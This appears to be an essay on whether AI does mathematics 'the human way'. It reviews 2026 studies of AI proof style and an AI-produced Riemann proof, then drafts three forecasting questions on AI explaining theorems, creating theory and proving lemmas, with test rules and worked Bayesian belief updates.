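Suppose a sceptic says, "AI proves theorems but does not do mathematics in the human way." This was a respectable view before the results of autumn 2026. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April, opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In September, twenty-five Fields medallists wrote in an open letter that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding.

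"The human way" could refer to style. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* without seeing his proofs, then compared which earlier results each proof cited. They measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of citations they shared by the number of different citations across both. Proofs from separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another, but 0.37 with Euclid's. About 40% of the AI's citations were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% of Euclid's.

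So the difference in style is real and measurable, but it is weaker evidence about mathematics than it seems to be. If Euclid cites four results and a model cites the same four plus six definitions he took for granted, the measure is 0.4 even though the argument is the same. Li and colleagues found that about 73% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's path, compared with 93% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. They did not have living mathematicians do the same exercise. A forecasting question about this measure would be very easy to settle, but hardly anyone would care about the answer.

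"The human way" could also mean whatever is left for people to do. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that people assessing a mathematician's paper subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce. That may be a fair way to give credit, but as a definition of the human way it would make the sceptic right forever, like Larry Tesler's line that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

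The more promising meaning is explaining results and creating new theory. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp and share. Code that nobody can follow isn't yet a proof under that definition, but this is a claim about what the word "proof" means. They also imply that people learn little from such code, which can be tested. Landymore (2026) reported in late November, in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Levent Alpöge had released no readable paper with the code. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

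As for theory, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts the nineteenth-century mathematician Abel's original proof, now largely forgotten, with the concepts of his contemporary Galois, which transformed algebra. The same article reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. A sceptic who doubts this is therefore disputing a prediction that someone has actually made.

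Before writing the questions, the two sides should check what has already happened. The sceptic can no longer claim that "AI can't solve open problems in many fields", because Leech and colleagues describe October's results as covering most broad areas of mathematics. The sceptic also can't say that AI always needs a person to steer it, because Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that most of those results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to OpenAI.

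The agreed claim might then be: "Until the end of 2028, AI will not come close to working mathematicians at explaining theorems or creating theory." The sceptic and the enthusiast draft three questions, each about the result of a test that an independent organiser runs.

| Question | Test | Yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | For each of 12 new theorems, an AI system and a mathematician each write a 20-page explanation. Two groups of ten graduate students read one each, then solve the same problems. | The AI's readers do at least as well for 4 or more theorems |
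| Theory | In each of 12 areas, an AI system and a mathematician each write a paper with a new definition, a theorem that uses it and a conjecture. Three specialists vote on which idea they would rather build on, without knowing who wrote it. | The AI wins 4 or more areas |
| Breadth | Mathematicians in 20 fields each supply three lemmas they have proved but not published. | One AI system proves at least one lemma in 18 or more fields |

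In the first two questions, an AI system as good as the mathematicians would win at least 4 of the 12 comparisons about 93% of the time. A system with a 10% chance of winning each comparison would do so about 3% of the time. The claim uses the phrase "come close to" because a system can pass while losing most of the comparisons.

The same rules apply to all three:

- *Dates.* Only work written between 1 February 2027 and 31 December 2028 (UTC) counts. The organiser may hold one round a year.
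- *Conditions.* The organiser runs the AI system itself and spends at most $5,000 on each piece of work. The system may search the web and run code. People may tell it the task and the rules, but nothing else.
- *Disguise.* An editor rewrites the theory papers in a common style. Three other mathematicians then see only the reference lists and one page of proof, and guess which papers are the AI's. If they are right in 10 or more areas, the editor tries again before the specialists vote.
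- *Borderline cases.* A paper loses if it has an error that its judges can't fix in a day, or if its main idea is already in print. This applies to people and machines alike.
- *Source.* The organiser publishes every paper, score and vote. If it holds no round by the deadline, another group may test systems that existed on that date, using the same rules, until 30 June 2029.
- *Judges.* Each side names one mathematician who has no bet on the result and no job or shares in an AI company. Those two choose a third and a reserve. They decide by majority whether the organiser followed the rules.
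- *Settlement.* A yes becomes final 90 days after the report. If every round fails, the answer is no. If nobody holds a round, the question is void.
- *Amendments.* Both sides must agree in writing before a round begins, and they record the change in a public log.

The disguise rule is based on Li and colleagues' findings. A specialist who noticed that a paper kept citing basic definitions could guess that a machine wrote it, and might vote accordingly.

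The start date means nothing from 2026 can settle these questions. Experts may already have judged a theory that an AI made. Such a verdict wouldn't count as an answer, but both sides should look for one before they estimate how likely a yes is.

Each side then writes down what a yes would show. The sceptic might write, "If AI passes the theory test, I will stop telling students that this part of the subject is safe from automation." Tetlock would have each side also say how far an answer would change its mind. For this they need two numbers, the chance of a yes if the limit is real and the chance if it isn't. Suppose the sceptic is 60% sure that the limit is real and thinks a yes on theory is 10% likely if it is and 70% likely if it isn't. Then

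belief after a yes = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.18

belief after a no = (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

The table does the same for the other questions, with likelihoods that the sceptic might choose.

| Question | Chance of yes if the limit is real | Chance of yes if it isn't | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10% | 70% | 18% | 82% |
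| Explanation | 30% | 80% | 36% | 84% |
| Breadth | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The sceptic thinks AI is more likely to pass the explanation test than the theory test, because a system might write a good textbook chapter by imitating other textbooks. If AI passed both tests and they were independent evidence, the sceptic's belief would fall to about 7%. The tests overlap somewhat, so the right figure is probably between 7% and 18%.

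An enthusiast who starts at 20% and accepts the same likelihoods for the theory question would move to about 3% after a yes and 43% after a no. A yes would narrow the gap between the enthusiast and the sceptic from 40 points to about 14. A no would leave the gap at 39 points, though both would have moved towards the sceptic's view. If they disagree about the likelihoods, they should at least write down both sets, because that may turn out to be what they really disagree about.

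The two sides should drop the breadth question before they spend money on referees, even though it looked as good as the others when they drafted it. Neither answer would give anyone a reason to change their mind. The best entry in First Proof's October round solved nine problems out of ten, and a system that kept up that rate would almost certainly pass. Neither side thinks a limit on explaining or creating theory would make much difference to the result, so the likelihood of a pass is 90% with or without such a limit.
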